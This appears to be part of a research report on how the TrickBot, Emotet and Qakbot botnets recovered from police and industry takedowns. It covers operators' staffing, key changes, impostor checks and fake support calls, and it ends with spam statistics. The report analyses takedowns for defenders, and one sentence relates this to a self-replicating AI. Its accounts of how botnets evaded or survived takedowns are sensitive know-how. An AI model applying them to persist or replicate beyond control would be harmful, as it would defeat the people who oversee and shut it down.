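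Intel 471's Jason Passwaters called cybercriminals "students of takedowns" and warned that a failed attempt shows them which weaknesses to fix. TechTarget's *After a brief pause, Trickbot rebounds from takedown efforts* reports that, according to a CrowdStrike executive, the group had tried to prevent a repeat of the false-file attack. But Intel 471's chief executive, Mark Arena, thought a similar attack might still be possible, because TrickBot's administrators needed some way to send new configurations to their bots. Anyone who gained the administrators' access could use it too.

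### Staff, shifts and wages

In early 2022 a Ukrainian researcher leaked the internal chats of Conti, the ransomware group that worked with TrickBot. The security firm Northwave counted about 169,000 messages from June 2020 to March 2022. They cover the attacks on TrickBot, but have a gap of about two months starting on 17 November 2020, just after the new version appeared. Check Point Research found that the messages are also full of Russian slang that automatic translation garbles.

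The chats describe an organisation much like a company. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) lists separate teams for writing malware, testing it against antivirus programs, running servers, studying other people's software and breaking into networks, as well as a personnel department that was always recruiting. A manager put the staff at 62 on 18 July 2021 and the number of salaried employees at 87 twelve days later. Most earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month, paid in bitcoin on the 1st and 15th. The same manager said good programmers could make $5,000 to $10,000. These figures date from after the attacks, so the staff may have been larger or smaller in autumn 2020.

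A second leak concerned TrickBot's own members. Cyjax's *Who is Trickbot* (2022) describes TrickBot's servers, development teams and "crypter" group, which disguised malware to get it past antivirus software. Proteus Cyber's *Inside The Russian Cybergang Attacking Ukraine* adds that most developers earned about $2,000 a month and had line managers.

Much of this staff's work was routine adaptation. Microsoft released new detection data for its Defender antivirus program about every four hours, and a Conti manager nicknamed Bentley told a new employee to retest the group's files each time. If Defender recognised a file, the tester sent it back to be disguised again. Employees worked five days a week on staggered schedules, so somebody was always available to deal with the botnet or answer a victim. Doing this work every day prepared the organisation well for an attack like the one on 22 September.

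It was also cheap to run. Paying 87 employees $2,000 a month each would cost $174,000 a month. The probable Ridgeview ransom would have covered that for nearly two years, though a partner in the attack was due a share and senior members earned more.

Even so, the group often damaged its own botnets. On 23 September 2020, the day after the first false file, an employee nicknamed Carter admitted forgetting to pay for a domain name that controlled Anchor, another of the group's programs, and thought the group had probably lost the bots as a result. Requests for money to cover overdue server and domain bills appear in the chats several times a week. In March 2021 the fund for these bills was $1,240 short. Low-level staff complained of exhaustion and monotony, and many left.

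### Why TrickBot closed

TrickBot survived the 2020 attacks and recovered in 2021. Ladutska and colleagues at Check Point identified more than 140,000 victims in 149 countries in roughly the year after the takedown, and ranked TrickBot as the most common malware in May, June and September. In November its bots helped Emotet return. We can't directly compare the 140,000 victims with the earlier figure of a million, because Check Point counted only the victims it could see, over a much shorter period.

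Yet within months the operators shut it down. *The TrickBot Saga's Finale Has Aired*, which Boguslavskiy wrote for the security firm AdvIntel in February 2022, explains the shutdown as a business decision. By the end of 2021, Conti was the only customer for TrickBot's bots and had taken on several of its best developers and managers. Defenders knew TrickBot so well that they could detect it easily, so Conti stopped using it and focused on BazarBackdoor, a stealthier program from the same developers. TrickBot shut down later in February 2022, and the leaked chats confirm this, according to a news report copied by Vulners. In May 2025, Spamhaus, which tracks malicious servers, described TrickBot as not actively operating.

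Boguslavskiy drew on private messages between Conti and TrickBot members, which outsiders cannot check. It is also unclear how separate the two groups had ever been. CrowdStrike treated TrickBot, Ryuk and Conti as products of a single group in 2020, and Fokker and Tologonov (2022), who studied the leaked chats, wrote of a "Conti-TrickBot enterprise". The acquisition Boguslavskiy describes may therefore have been closer to a reorganisation.

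The 2020 attacks probably did not directly cause TrickBot's closure, since it operated for another 16 months and was widespread for much of that time. The attacks may have pushed the group to rely on BazarLoader sooner, but the group was already developing that program. Detection better explains why TrickBot lost its value, and it fits the constant retesting in the chats. Detection alone does not explain the closure, because a group with no alternative might have rewritten TrickBot or accepted poorer results. Conti had a newer tool and the people who had built it, so it could shut TrickBot down.

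Those people carried on after TrickBot closed. When their chats leaked, members hurriedly deleted servers to protect themselves, then set up new ones elsewhere. README's *Inside the Conti leaks rattling the cybercrime underground* reports that the group named more than two dozen new victims on its website in the first days of March 2022.

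## Emotet: rebuilding after the network was lost

In January 2021, police took over Emotet's servers and cut the operators off from their bots, a much heavier loss than TrickBot's. The operators had no network left to repair, so that November, three months before TrickBot closed, they began building a new one, starting with PCs that TrickBot had already infected.

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing from bank accounts and grew into one of the largest loaders. It spread by email. The malware copied messages from infected PCs, and the operators turned them into replies that seemed to continue real conversations but carried a harmful document or link. Other bots sent these replies. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team found that a single bot could send a dozen or more emails a minute. By September 2019 the operators were running three separate botnets.

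### Police inside the servers

Police in eight countries acted together against Emotet on 26 January 2021, after mapping its network for nearly two years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, foreign police working with the FBI got into Emotet's servers and replaced the malware there with a file of their own. The bots were programmed to fetch updates from these servers, so they downloaded the police file as if it were a new version. The file stopped the operators from communicating with the bots. Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) adds that the infected machines then connected to servers under police control.

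The false files that reached TrickBot's bots in 2020 worked in a similar way, but TrickBot's operators still had their servers and could send a correction. Emotet's operators had lost their servers along with the bots.

The police update also carried a removal date, 25 April 2021, when it uninstalled Emotet from the computers that had received it. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* describes this as wiping out the entire botnet, which slightly overstates the result, because the update could reach only machines that contacted servers under police control. However, a PC that missed the update was of little use to the operators, since the servers it was set up to contact were gone or controlled by police.

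Investigators found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers worldwide that appeared to have been infected with Emotet between 1 April 2020 and 17 January 2021, including more than 45,000 in the United States. The number infected on any one day was probably much lower. *Emotet Redux* (2022), by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, gives an average of about 40,000 active bots a day in 2019.

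### Servers, money and arrests

Published counts of the servers vary widely. Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian cyberpolice dismantles international hacking scheme* mentions 90 in Europe and the United States, while the National Crime Agency's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021) gives at least 700 worldwide. The higher figure probably includes hacked websites and relays. Roman Hüssy, who maintains a public list of botnet controllers, counted about 98 active Emotet control servers before 25 January (Krebs on Security, 2021). Two days later he counted 20, some of which police may have been running.

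The British agency also found that over two years the group moved $10.5 million through a single cryptocurrency platform and spent almost $500,000 on its infrastructure, or about $21,000 a month. That is roughly an eighth of what 87 Conti employees might have cost in wages. The $10.5 million is not a measure of profit, since the same money can pass through an account more than once and the group may have used other platforms. But even a small part of it would have paid for new servers, so their cost is unlikely to explain why Emotet was inactive for ten months.

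Accounts of the arrests conflict. On 27 January Ukrainian police announced that they had identified two Ukrainians and were taking steps to detain them. Sources told Krebs on Security that there had been several arrests in Europe. *Keeping Up with the Emotets* (Boyarchuk, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) says Ukrainian police arrested two people who deployed and managed Emotet's network. By all these accounts, the police had found people who kept the servers running, while the core group was widely believed to be in Russia. At a briefing on the takedown, an FBI specialist said the bureau expected attempts to rebuild Emotet, according to CyberScoop.

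Boyarchuk and colleagues note that other loaders, including BazarLoader and IcedID, filled the gap left by Emotet, so criminals who had relied on it did not have to wait for its return. Although the takedown stopped Emotet's own infections for ten months, it must therefore have prevented fewer ransomware attacks than Emotet's disappearance alone would suggest.

### The return on 14 November 2021

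At about 9.26 p.m. UTC on Sunday 14 November 2021, programs that researchers used to monitor TrickBot received an order to download an unfamiliar file, compiled only 35 minutes earlier. cyber.wtf's *tl;dr* (2021) explains that automated analysis labelled the file as Emotet. The researchers doubted this at first because police had taken Emotet down, but a manual check supported the label. Cisco's security research group, Talos, saw several TrickBot servers send the same order to bots from various TrickBot campaigns.

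Suppose TrickBot had infected an accountant's PC that summer. On 14 November the PC receives the order to download and run Emotet, so two botnets now control it. The Emotet file contains the addresses of 20 command servers, and Emotet contacts one to download more modules. In Unit 42's laboratory tests in January, PCs typically began sending spam 35 to 45 minutes after infection. At a dozen emails a minute, the accountant's PC could send more than 17,000 a day.

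This is why a fairly small number of borrowed PCs was enough. Cryptolaemus, a group of researchers who had tracked Emotet for years, told The Record that the new botnet did not seem very large and was not yet sending spam. According to Unit 42, it was sending a large volume of spam by Monday 15 November. From then on, Emotet could reach new victims through its own spam.

Thirteen months earlier, Emotet had done the same for TrickBot, installing new copies of it while Microsoft was disabling TrickBot's servers.

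### What had survived

The evidence that parts of Emotet survived the takedown is strongest for its code. The new samples disguised their instructions in the same style as samples from 2020, and somebody had changed the encryption and added commands, which is hard to do without the source code. According to HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, Vitali Kremez of the security firm AdvIntel concluded that the takedown had not kept the operators from obtaining the tool that builds the malware.

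At least one important person also remained free. In the leaked Conti chats, a member nicknamed Stern asked on 24 February 2021 whether someone called Veron was working yet, and the manager Bentley answered that he would start in March. Cofense, an email security company, identifies Veron as Emotet's primary operator, relying partly on a TrickBot chat in which members discuss his two nicknames. If that is right, he had a new job within weeks of losing his botnet. But the identification depends on nicknames and, even if correct, does not show how many of his colleagues came with him.

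Several research teams watched TrickBot's bots receive the command to install Emotet, making this the best-documented part of the recovery. The police file had disconnected computers from Emotet but left other malware in place, including any TrickBot that Emotet had delivered. Some computers still infected with TrickBot may later have helped restart Emotet, though nobody has traced individual machines from one botnet to the other.

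Emotet's customers also remained. According to Security Affairs, AdvIntel claimed that Conti had persuaded a former Emotet operator to rebuild the botnet. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* reports that AdvIntel believed Conti wanted to resume a partnership that had helped it get into victims' networks. The chats fit this account, since they place Veron among Conti's staff eight months before Emotet returned. They are weaker evidence that Conti asked for the rebuilding, because Veron could have proposed it himself.

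The operators may also have kept some stolen email. Cisco Talos noticed that many of the first new messages replied to conversations from October 2020, three months before the takedown. Dutch police had seized a database of stolen addresses and passwords, but other copies may have survived. TrickBot's operators may instead have supplied the messages, or Emotet may have found the old conversations on newly infected PCs.

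None of this explains why Emotet took ten months to return. TrickBot was among the most common malware for much of 2021, so a partner was available well before November. The operators may have needed time to rewrite the code, or the raids may have made them cautious. Kremez pointed to a shortage of loaders for hire by late 2021, which would have made a new Emotet more profitable than it would have been in spring. If that was the reason, the delay had more to do with profit than with the difficulty of rebuilding.

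### New keys and a test for impostors

Some changes in the new version made it harder to repeat the January takedown, while others were improvements its developers might have made anyway.

| Change | When | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve encryption instead of RSA, with one key for encrypting traffic and another for verifying it | November 2021 | Anyone holding the old botnet's keys could not use them on the new one |
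| An encrypted web connection (HTTPS) to the command servers | November 2021 | Defenders could read the traffic less easily |
| Separate modules that report a PC's running programs and hardware | November 2021 and October 2022 | Researchers were posing as infected PCs |
| More scrambling of the program's structure | From November 2021 | Analysts could work out what the code did |
| Modules that steal mail and contacts from Thunderbird | After the return | The older modules worked only with Outlook |
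| A module that steals payment cards saved in Chrome | By mid-2022 | The operators wanted more income from each victim |

Nobody outside the group knows exactly why the operators replaced the keys. The new keys would shut out anyone who had taken the old ones from a seized server. But someone who controlled the new servers and obtained the new signing key could again take over the botnet from inside by sending the bots a file.

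WeLiveSecurity's *What's up with Emotet* (2023), published by the security firm ESET, explains that the operators tested for impostors by using the information about each PC to tell real victims from researchers' machines. Boyarchuk and colleagues still got past the test with a modified copy of Emotet, which they used to collect updates from its servers. They also extracted the hidden list of server addresses from 98% of about 24,000 samples.

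The operators also went back to running separate botnets, now two instead of three. In the first half of 2022, Boyarchuk and colleagues found 328 server addresses, only one of which appeared in both botnets. With separate servers, one botnet can keep running if the other fails, and the operators can move bots between them. Similar separation had not protected the original Emotet, because police acted against the whole operation at once.

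### A smaller botnet

The second Emotet spread widely, but by most measures it was smaller than the first. Black Lotus Labs counted about 130,000 bots in 179 countries between 14 November 2021 and early March 2022, or about 36,000 a month. The police count of 1.6 million computers for the first Emotet works out to 167,000 a month. The comparison is rough because the two counts used different methods and the new botnet gained few bots until mid-January.

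Black Lotus Labs' own earlier measurements make a fairer comparison. In 2019 it saw about 40,000 bots a day and more than 300 command servers in one month. In the new botnet's first four months it found only about 200 servers, which lasted 29 days on average, down from 38. The number of active bots fell to 2,855 after 4 March 2022. Black Lotus Labs had blocked traffic to some of Emotet's servers, which may have contributed to the drop. The number had risen to 6,435 by the time the lab published its findings.

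The first Emotet had also turned some victims' PCs into relays by opening a port on their home routers. These relays made up as much as 80% of the command servers that Black Lotus Labs reported in 2019. The researchers found none in the new botnet, so the operators had not restored all of their old design.

Other firms reported a stronger recovery. Ladutska and colleagues put Emotet's activity in late 2021 at at least half its level in January 2021, just before the takedown. SensorsTechForum's *Emotet Malware Activity 2022* (2022) cites AdvIntel's count of 1,267,598 infections worldwide in the year to date. That is nearly ten times the Black Lotus Labs count, although it covers a longer period and may include PCs that Emotet infected more than once.

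The new botnet also delivered a narrower range of malware. Its first known delivery, confirmed by Cryptolaemus by 7 December 2021, was Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing network security that intruders use to control a victim's network. ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus* quotes Proofpoint's finding, from late 2022, that Emotet had not consistently delivered anything else since 2021. Proofpoint took the arrival of IcedID, another loader, as the sign that Emotet was fully working again. For most of the year after its return, Emotet's operators seem to have served mainly the ransomware groups they already knew. Intel 471 judged with high confidence that the targets of Emotet's spam would become potential victims of Conti.

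### After Microsoft blocked macros

At first the operators adapted quickly when a method stopped working. On 30 November 2021 they began abusing App Installer, a Windows feature for installing software from a web page. Microsoft shut down the servers that hosted the harmful files and later disabled the feature. The operators tried App Installer at least once more in December, then switched to links that led to Excel files. By 21 January 2022 they were attaching the files to emails again.

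Many of these changes were small. Boyarchuk and colleagues observed nine waves of attacks in the first half of 2022 and examined the steps by which almost 20,000 samples installed Emotet. They found 139 different sequences of programs, but the four most common accounted for about 80% of the samples. Most sequences still began when somebody opened an Office document and allowed its macros to run.

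A macro is a small program stored inside a Word or Excel file. Early in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would block macros by default in files from the internet. It introduced the change in April, withdrew it for a time after users complained, and finished introducing it in July. WeLiveSecurity reports a sharp fall in Emotet infections and no significant activity that summer. In the earlier model of a loader, Microsoft's change reduced s, the number of new infections a week, without disrupting Emotet's servers or operators.

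The operators experimented with shortcut files and Excel add-ins, and in late 2022 they were again sending hundreds of thousands of emails a day. Their emails still reached inboxes, but they no longer had an equally good way to infect recipients' computers. After another break of about three months, they prepared a new campaign. Trend Micro's *Emotet returns, now adopts binary padding for evasion* lists 104 new command server deployments between 25 January and 7 March 2023.

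Around 8 March, the emails that followed carried Word documents with the kind of macro that Microsoft now blocked. Within about a week, the operators had switched to files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, with a harmful script hidden behind a "View" button. Cisco Talos' *Emotet switches to OneNote* notes that several other groups had made the same change after the macro block. On 20 March, though, Emotet's operators sent fake US tax forms that again relied on macros. Both new botnets became inactive at the beginning of April.

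WeLiveSecurity thought the most likely reason was that the operators had failed to find an effective new method, and the timing supports this. But the operators had also lost TrickBot, which closed in February 2022, and Emotet itself may have changed hands. The researchers could not confirm rumours that somebody had bought one or both halves of the botnet in January 2023. They did find a new function that recorded each step the malware took, perhaps to help a programmer who didn't fully understand it. The operators were also installing spam modules widely, though they had previously installed them only on machines they considered safe. If somebody did buy the botnet, they may have acquired the code and the bots without the experience of the people who built them.

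Emotet had already gone quiet for more than five months in 2020, with no takedown to explain it, so the researchers were right in July 2023 not to treat three months of silence as the end. By early December 2026 it had been quiet for more than three and a half years, without any prominent report of a return. Emotet is probably finished as a working botnet, although someone may still have the code.

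Restarting would also be harder without a partner like TrickBot. In May 2024 police acted against several loaders at once, including IcedID, Bumblebee and what remained of TrickBot. Eurojust's *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024) calls this a follow-up to the Emotet takedown. Joint action of this kind leaves fewer working botnets that the others can use to restart.

In 2021 the police removed or cut off almost every copy of Emotet, which would have ended a worm that had no operators. Emotet's operators were able to start again, but only after ten months and with another group's bots. The new botnet lasted less than 17 months, with long interruptions, whereas the first had lasted more than six years.

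## Qakbot: operators who carried on without their botnet

Qakbot's operators lost control of their bots in August 2023, much as Emotet's had in 2021. They later released a new version of the malware but do not seem to have rebuilt a large network with it. According to US prosecutors, the operators went on collecting ransoms, by phoning employees and pretending to be technical support.

Qakbot appeared around 2008 as a program for stealing from bank accounts, and from 2019 its operators mainly supplied ransomware groups with access to infected computers. The security firm ReliaQuest found that Qakbot made up nearly a third of the loaders it observed in the first half of 2023 (cited in Krebs on Security, 2023).

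By then the operators had redesigned their network several times in response to defenders. *Tracking 15 Years of Qakbot Development* (2024), a history by the security firm Zscaler published on Security Boulevard, traces the changes. The first versions contained fixed addresses for command servers, but domain registrars suspended the domains. The operators then had the malware generate up to 5,000 backup domain names at a time, but looking up so many names created conspicuous traffic. By about 2020 they had stopped generating domains and were using infected PCs as relays. They had also added digital signatures in 2016 so that bots could reject orders from outsiders, but none of these changes would protect the botnet from someone who had the operators' keys.

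### Operation Duck Hunt

The FBI got those keys during an investigation in which it also gained access to computers that Qakbot's administrators used. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Application for Warrant by Telephone Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2703* (2023) describes some of what the FBI found on them. One server ran 12 virtual PCs, each with a different antivirus program, on which the operators apparently tested newly disguised copies of Qakbot. Two other servers appeared to hold email taken from victims' mail servers, 333 gigabytes from one company and 55 from another. The operators had also named spam campaigns after Trump, Biden and Obama.

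On 25 August 2023 the FBI and its foreign partners began Operation Duck Hunt. They took over the relays and used them to send the bots an uninstaller, following the plan in the FBI's affidavit.

Secureworks' *Law Enforcement Takes Down Qakbot* reports that the security firm, which was monitoring the botnet, saw the FBI's first files go out to infected machines at 23:27 UTC. Qakbot's processes on a PC exchanged messages through an internal channel whose name the malware calculated separately for each machine. The FBI's file calculated the same name and sent Qakbot's own shutdown command through the channel. Qakbot set itself to start with Windows only when it detected that the user was shutting the computer down. Because the file stopped it before then, the malware did not run again after a restart.

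At about the same time, some of the operators' servers stopped responding and others were replaced. Infected PCs accepted commands only from a server with a certificate that could sign messages, which had kept outsiders from controlling them. Whoever ran the replacement servers evidently had such a certificate, so the PCs would now accept an outsider's commands.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that the FBI identified more than 700,000 infected computers, including over 200,000 in the United States. According to the department's earlier affidavit, the larger figure counts computers with an active infection at some point between September 2022 and 15 June 2023. It does not measure the botnet's size in August or the number of computers cleaned. Krebs on Security put the number cleaned by the day of the announcement in the tens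 of thousands.

Authorities in seven countries took part. They seized more than 50 servers and about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, but the Justice Department declined to say whether anyone had been arrested. They also gave Spamhaus a list of the hacked email accounts that had sent Qakbot's messages, so it could ask email providers to reset the passwords.

According to the affidavit, victims paid a total of $58 million in ransoms, and the administrators received fees from that money. Secureworks reported that the operators themselves received about $58 million in ransom payments between October 2021 and April 2023, which would overstate their income before the takedown.

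News reports have described several events as Qakbot's return, including an email campaign that began before the takedown, a new version of the malware and a switch to fake support calls.

### An email campaign that was already running

In early August 2023, about three weeks before the takedown, somebody began sending emails that carried Ransom Knight, a ransomware program, and Remcos, which gives an attacker remote control of a PC. Cisco Talos linked the emails to people behind Qakbot and found that the emails continued after the FBI acted. Some attachments had file names that referred to invoices dated 26 to 29 August.

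The link depends on shortcut files in the emails. A Windows shortcut can record details of the computer that created it, including its drive's serial number. These files came from a machine that had also made files for earlier Qakbot campaigns. Talos had moderate confidence in the connection. One reason for caution is that Qakbot's main operators had started erasing such details after Talos described the technique in January 2023, so either they had become careless or an associate with access to the same machine was responsible.

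The emails started before the takedown, so they could not have been a response to it. Talos inferred from them that the FBI had disabled Qakbot's command servers but not the systems that sent its spam. If so, the operators still had part of what they needed to rebuild. But Talos had not seen anyone distribute Qakbot itself since the takedown, so the campaign is evidence that some of the operators were still working, not that their botnet had survived.

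### A new version in December

Qakbot itself reappeared on 11 December 2023. Help Net Security's *Qakbot returns in fresh assault on hospitality sector* describes a small campaign that Microsoft found, the first Qakbot campaign since the takedown. Hospitality businesses received an email from someone posing as an employee of the US tax service, with a PDF called "GuestListVegas". A link in the PDF downloaded an installer that ran Qakbot. According to The Hacker News (2023), the operators had generated the malware the same day, and it had a new version number, 5.0.

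Zscaler found that the new version ran on 64-bit Windows and encrypted its traffic with AES, a stronger method. It also added a layer of encryption to the text inside the program, which analysts read to work out what malware does. SC Media's *Updated QBot malware variants discovered* reports that samples examined by the security firm Sophos displayed a fake Adobe installation window and launched Qakbot whichever option the user clicked.

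The new version of Qakbot was unfinished. Binary Defense's *New QakBot Campaign* describes minor changes and various bugs. The version numbers in Zscaler's list of samples rose from 5.0.0.326 on 11 December to 5.0.0.486 on 22 January, so somebody was revising the program often. In Computer Weekly's *New variants of Qakbot malware under development*, Andrew Brandt of Sophos concludes that someone with access to the original source code was experimenting with new builds.

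These changes made Qakbot harder to detect and analyse, but they did little about the weakness the FBI had exploited, because better encryption does not keep out an investigator who has the keys. The operators may have replaced their keys and secured their own computers, but neither step would be visible in a sample of the malware.

The new version was an attempt to rebuild, and it does not seem to have got far. Emotet's operators had borrowed TrickBot's bots and were sending large amounts of spam within about a day of their return, but there is no comparable report of a new Qakbot network, or any prominent count of its bots. In the latest clear sighting of the malware in use, Microsoft saw a criminal group install it in attacks from mid-April 2024. By then Qakbot was one of several tools the attackers put on a PC after talking to its user on the phone.

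### Customers find other suppliers

Qakbot's customers also had to replace it. According to Duo Security's summary of Mandiant's research, the group that used the Black Basta ransomware most had relied almost exclusively on Qakbot infections to get into victims' networks. After the takedown, the group switched briefly to a loader called DarkGate. In 2024 it turned to another program, SilentNight, which it spread mainly through malicious advertisements instead of email.

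The interruption to Black Basta was probably short. KELA's *Surviving the QakBot Takedown* says that losing Qakbot could have affected the gang, but that it seemed to be operating again two months later. A loader's customers can therefore recover faster than its operators, because the customers only need to find another seller.

### Fake calls from the IT department

Before making a fake support call, the attackers set off a "spam bomb", using automated tools to sign an employee up for a large number of email subscriptions. Suppose they have the name and number of an office administrator at an engineering company. One morning, the administrator receives hundreds of newsletters and confirmation messages. Few look like malware, because most come from real businesses. Then someone phones, claims to be from the IT department and offers to stop the emails.

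In the attacks Microsoft observed in 2024, the caller persuaded the victim to open Quick Assist, a Windows tool that lets another person view or control the screen. The attackers, whom Microsoft called Storm-1811, then installed remote-control programs and malware, including Qakbot, and finally Black Basta ransomware. Their methods closely match those that US prosecutors attribute to Qakbot's operators, but that does not prove they were the same people. ReliaQuest found that outsiders who had worked on Qakbot or DarkGate took part in Black Basta's leaked chats, which shows that the groups were at least in contact.

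The main source for the operators' part in such attacks is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) of Rustam Gallyamov, a Russian whom a Los Angeles grand jury charged on 2 May 2025. Prosecutors allege that he had led the Qakbot group since 2008. They say he and his associates researched companies, picked IT and administrative staff as targets for spam bombs and fake support calls, and sold or gave the resulting access to ransomware gangs. No court has tested these allegations at trial.

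For six companies attacked between October 2021 and February 2023, the indictment lists both a Qakbot infection and a later payment to Gallyamov. The payments came 3 to 36 days after the infections and ranged from about 2.3 to 19.2 bitcoin. Prosecutors describe each payment as his share of a ransom.

Two more payments followed in January 2025, some 17 months after the takedown. On 17 January Gallyamov allegedly received 19.8142 bitcoin as his share of a ransom from a Pennsylvania technology company that Black Basta had attacked. A week later he allegedly received 9.417 bitcoin from a Maryland insurance company attacked by another ransomware gang, Cactus. The indictment lists no Qakbot infection at either company. It also does not specify how the attackers got in, though the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme*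 dates the most recent spam bomb attacks to January 2025.

The January payments look similar to the earlier ones in bitcoin, but they were worth more in dollars because the price of bitcoin had risen to around $100,000. The Pennsylvania payment was worth about $2 million, whereas the most valuable of the six earlier payments was worth about $750,000 when it arrived.

### A larger share of each ransom

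Gallyamov's alleged share of each ransom also grew. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Forfeiture* (2025), a civil suit to keep the money seized from him, lists the amounts of several ransoms that the payments came from.

| Date of payment | Source of the ransom | Ransom (bitcoin) | Paid to Gallyamov (bitcoin) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Unnamed | 143.5 | 63.14 | 44% |
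| October 2022 | New York law firm | 15.61 | 1.56 | 10% |
| March 2023 | New York law firm | 40.20 | 4.02 | 10% |
| March 2023 | Colorado technology company | 179.76 | 17.98 | 10% |
| December 2024 | New Jersey company | 15.94 | 12.75 | 80% |
| January 2025 | Wisconsin company | 20.27 | 14.19 | 70% |
| January 2025 | Pennsylvania company | 28.31 | 19.81 | 70% |
| January 2025 | Maryland company | 9.42 | 9.42 | 100% |

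The percentages for 2022 and 2023 are less certain than they look, because the ransomware gangs pooled money from several victims. In October 2022, for example, the coins that reached Gallyamov as his 10% of the law firm's ransom had come from a different victim. The payment of 63.14 bitcoin was an exception to the usual 10%, and an associate described it in a message as half of what remained after a 12% deduction.

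The rise may have come from the group doing more of the work than a loader's operators usually do. If Gallyamov's group now chose the company, tricked the employee and perhaps broke into the rest of the network, it could ask for most of the ransom. Or he may have received the money on behalf of several people and paid them later, in which case the 2025 amounts would overstate his personal income. The complaint records transfers to associates in earlier years, including $15,000 in digital dollars to each of three people on 30 December 2022.

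The last four payments in the table total about 56 bitcoin, worth more than $5 million, and arrived within five weeks. The August 2023 seizure had taken $8.6 million. Because prosecutors selected the payments, they do not establish what the group earned in a typical month. But they do suggest that the group was still in business after losing both its botnet and its savings.

### Seizures and an absent defendant

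The August 2023 seizure included more than 170 bitcoin and over $4 million in digital dollars. On 25 April 2025 the FBI seized over 30 more bitcoin and over $700,000 more in digital dollars. When the Justice Department sued for all of it on 22 May 2025, it was worth more than $24 million. Most of the increase in value since 2023 came from the higher price of bitcoin.

The 30.86 bitcoin seized in April is close to the combined 29.23 from the Pennsylvania and Maryland payments, so the FBI may have seized that money before Gallyamov moved it. Most of the New Jersey and Wisconsin money had already left his wallets for exchange services by then, too late for the FBI to seize it.

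Gallyamov faces one charge of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and one of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, with a maximum sentence of 25 years. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the charges in *Russian National and Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted*, he was 48, believed to be in Russia and not in custody. By early December 2026 there had been no prominent report of an arrest, a trial or a ruling on the seized money.

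### Whether substitution counts as replication

The fake support calls arguably count as a form of persistence, because the purpose of a takedown is to prevent harm. If the allegations are true, the group found another way into victims' networks, and 17 months after the takedown the same leader was still supplying access to ransomware gangs and companies were still paying. Counting only Qakbot infections would miss this harm and make the takedown look almost completely successful.

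But a group can persist without replicating. Qakbot infections helped produce more infections, because the operators used infected PCs as relays and used stolen mail to insert harmful messages into genuine email conversations. A successful phone call gives the group access to one company and perhaps a ransom, but it doesn't produce another caller. The group can use the money to hire more people, but its growth then depends on recruitment and training, like any business's.

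Suppose each caller gets into one company a month. Getting into 20 companies a month instead of ten would take ten more callers. With a loader, the same ten people could write one email and have thousands of machines send it. The phone calls depend almost entirely on human work, and the attackers can collect a ransom without maintaining a botnet.

Counting substitution as replication would also make "replication" too broad to be useful. A burglar who starts picking locks after a town installs better windows has adapted but hasn't copied anything. The fake calls are therefore better evidence that a criminal group can survive the loss of its tools than that a botnet can survive a takedown. The December 2023 version is closer to intelligence-backed replication, because somebody revised the code and tried to spread it again, but that attempt stayed small as far as anyone has reported.

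Qakbot's operators could switch methods partly because the uninstaller took away a source of income but left all of them able to keep working. If an AI ran only on the computers it had infected, deleting every copy would also delete the decision-maker.

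## How often takedowns hold, according to the studies

TrickBot, Emotet and Qakbot are well known partly because their operators came back, so they cannot show how often operators come back. Security firms have little more to write about a botnet that stays down after a police raid. A few research groups have compared sets of takedowns, using records of spam, malware downloads, domain name lookups and website traffic. Their conclusions depend heavily on what they measured and for how long. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, noted that there is no standard way to measure whether such operations work.

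### How long the relief lasts

The longest data series covers ten years of spam, from 2005 to 2014. Edwards (2016), in *Evidence-based Cybersecurity*, used messages sent to a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had ever published or used. The trap received more than 127 billion messages from 440 million internet addresses. Edwards matched the addresses to 260 internet providers in 60 countries, then divided the number that sent spam each week by the provider's number of customers. Since botnets often send spam, this is a rough estimate of the share of customers with infected computers.

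These rates jump around a great deal. At one Pakistani provider the rate rose more than 800-fold in a single week, so a fall after a takedown could easily be chance. Edwards therefore built a model that predicted each provider's rate from its rate the week before, along with national income, spam rates nearby and the provider's position in the wider network. He then added a term for the week of each takedown and for each of the six weeks that followed. In simplified form:

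ln W(t) = a ln W(t−1) + other factors + β₀B₀ + β₁B₁ + … + β₆B₆

W(t) is the spam rate in week t. B₀ equals 1 in the week of the takedown and 0 in all others, B₁ equals 1 only in the week after, and so on. Each β measures how far spam departed from what the model expected that week, and the cumulative effect is e^(β₀+…+β₆) − 1. For example, in November 2008 other networks disconnected McColo, a hosting company that served several spam botnets. In the first week β₀ was about −0.19, a fall of 17%. After six weeks the coefficients summed to about +0.37, a rise of 45%.

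| Date | Target | Method | First week | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | McColo | Cutting communications | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| December 2009 | Mariposa | Taking over command servers | +35.8% | +34.8% |
| March 2010 | Waledac | Cutting communications | No significant change | −3.5% |
| October 2010 | Spamit.com | Closed by its owners | No significant change | +6.1% |
| October 2010 | Bredolab | Seizure and arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
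| March 2011 | Rustock | Seizure | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| April 2011 | Coreflood | Cutting communications | −7.3% | +13.8% |
| September 2011 | Kelihos | Cutting communications | +6.4% | +31.6% |
| April 2012 | Kelihos, new version | Cutting communications | No significant change | +30.1% |
| June 2012 | Hermes-Carberp | Arrest | +21.4% | +9.0% |
| July 2012 | Grum | Cutting communications | −11.3% | +49.4% |
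| January 2013 | Virut | Cutting communications | −21.7% | +113.8% |

Six of the 12 events reduced spam in the first week, but only three were still reducing it after six weeks. Some figures combine the effects of two events that happened close together. The figures for Bredolab, for instance, include any effect of the closure of Spamit.com, a business that paid people to send spam.

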